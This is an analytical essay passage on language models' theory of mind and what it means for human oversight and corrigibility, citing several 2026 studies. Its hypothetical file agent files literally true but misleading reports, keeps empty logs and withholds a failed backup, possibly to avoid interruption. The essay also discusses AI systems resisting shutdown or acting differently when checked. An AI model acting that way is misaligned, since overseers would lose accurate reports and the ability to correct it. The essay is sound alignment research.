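Models get much better at predicting a person's behaviour when reminded what that person knows. When Gu and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet its own answer about what the person knew, its accuracy in predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a similar effect in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A reminder raised its accuracy from 28.9% to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0%, but lowered the model's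 accuracy in judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. The paper also tested reasoning about how people's mental states change over a series of scenes. Llama got 19.7% of those questions right, or 32.6% with examples, compared with about 13% for guessing.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that required acting on what others knew. Teams of agents did household tasks in a simulated home, where each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. In 7 of the 40 failures the researchers examined, an agent had a fact its partner needed but passed it on too late. In another 8, an agent did its own part but never made sure a teammate knew. A file agent that repaired the suspend command but left the administrator thinking it was still broken would make the second kind of error.

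The table compares how often models correctly stated what someone knew or believed with how often they put such knowledge to use.

| Test | Model | Stating it | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% (predicting behaviour) |
| Gu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% (predicting behaviour) |
| Saxena and colleagues, same stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 28.9% (predicting behaviour) |
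| Juneja and colleagues, standard tasks | Gemini-Pro | 27.5% | 39.2% (completing the task) |
| Juneja and colleagues, hard tasks | Gemini-Pro | 63.3% | 6.7% (completing the task) |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Gu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same stories and recorded 88.1% and 38.5%, a much smaller gap. On the hard household tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, but the researchers had generated those tasks using examples that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro acted successfully more often than it answered correctly.

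*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a general gap. In the study, models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms, rather than by persuading them. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks, a higher rate than the human participants achieved. On the tasks that involved false beliefs, it did about as well when acting as when answering questions about similar stories. However, its success varied more between settings than people's did, and the researchers had told it exactly which beliefs to produce. A file agent would have to work out which of the administrator's beliefs mattered.

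Overseers also have beliefs about what the agent knows. The administrator may not mention the auditors' deadline because she thinks the agent has already seen it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on layered beliefs like this, using stories in which each layer depended on a different event. In earlier tests, a model could often answer a complicated question from a single event that everyone had seen. GPT-6 Sol was right 92.0% of the time about one person's belief, 62.0% about what one person believed about another's belief, and 32.5% with four layers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5%, 33.0% and 16.0%.

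Four layers will seldom matter for oversight, but two matter quite often. Human participants, who could not reread the stories, also did badly with four. Designers may be able to help by having the system keep explicit records of who saw what. In an experiment by You and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol wrote such records and a simple program used them to look up the answer. Accuracy on written stories with four layers was 76%, compared with 42% when the model reasoned step by step. The file agent could keep a similar record of which alerts the administrator has opened.

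### Asking for less

An overseer's goals are also numerous. Nayebi cites his own related work, which shows that alignment runs into inherent limits when there are too many objectives. These limits apply even to agents with unlimited computing power, and even if alignment only has to be approximate and probable. If an AI had to match people on everything they value before it was safe, greater intelligence alone would not overcome these limits. Nayebi therefore wants designers to choose a small set of objectives.

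The five ranked objectives in his own design require little knowledge of people. In the version with a single decision, the agent scores +1 for deference if it waits for the human's approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. Its beliefs about her goals and competence don't affect that score, so it waits even for someone who often makes mistakes. For truthfulness, it scores +1 if every statement it makes is true. The misleading report "4,000 files tidied" earns the +1 because it is literally true, as does an empty log, since it contains no false statements.

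An agent of this kind could be obedient without tracking its overseer's beliefs at all. But Nayebi's proof that she benefits from the agent assumes that she is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, and an uninformative log makes vigilance much less useful to her. In the single-decision version, his bound on the chance of failure also requires the errors in the learned objectives to be small in every possible situation, including those unlike anything in training, where Yudkowsky expects learned corrigibility to fail.

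Developers' guidelines ask for more understanding than this, but they likewise avoid making deference depend on it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to consider people's immediate wants, deeper goals, unstated standards, right to make their own decisions, and wellbeing. Separately, it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may disagree openly and decline to take part in something, but should not resist by lying or sabotage. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, and asks models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. It also tells them not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

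Harms's objection to mixing corrigibility with other goals applies to such documents too. He counts GPT-5's refusal to provide the lyrics of a Beatles song as a small example of incorrigibility. The 2015 list is less strict, since a system can refuse a task and still let people retrain it.

### From understanding to deference

Christiano's argument does not show that a system that understands its overseers well will also defer to them, because it assumes an agent that already acts on its overseer's preferences. A better model of the overseer makes such an agent more reliable, but an agent with other aims could use the same model to pursue them.

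Harms illustrates the difference with birth control. People now understand that evolution shaped them to reproduce, and they use contraception anyway. An AI could likewise understand what its developers meant it to want and still want something else. The comparison shows that knowledge need not change motives, but not how often training will fail to produce the intended ones.

Slater and colleagues found that every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones. They called this a positive sign for alignment, but it is weak evidence about a model's motives. Creating a false belief is harder because the agent must also control what the person doesn't see, and the human participants showed the same pattern. The models were also following instructions in both cases, so their success shows what they could do when asked.

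Poor understanding can also look like a poor disposition. If the file agent doesn't mention the failed backup, it may be protecting its task from interruption, or it may know what the administrator believes but not see why that matters. Researchers could try to tell these apart with the reminders used in the theory-of-mind tests. They would run the agent twice in the same situation, once with a note that the administrator still trusts the backup, and see whether it warns her.

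If the agent warned her only when it had the note, it probably failed to use what it knew in the run without it. If it stayed silent in both runs, researchers would have more reason to suspect its goals, although Llama still made many mistakes after a reminder. The note might also lead the agent to infer that somebody was checking, so researchers would need to include similar notes about unimportant matters in both runs.
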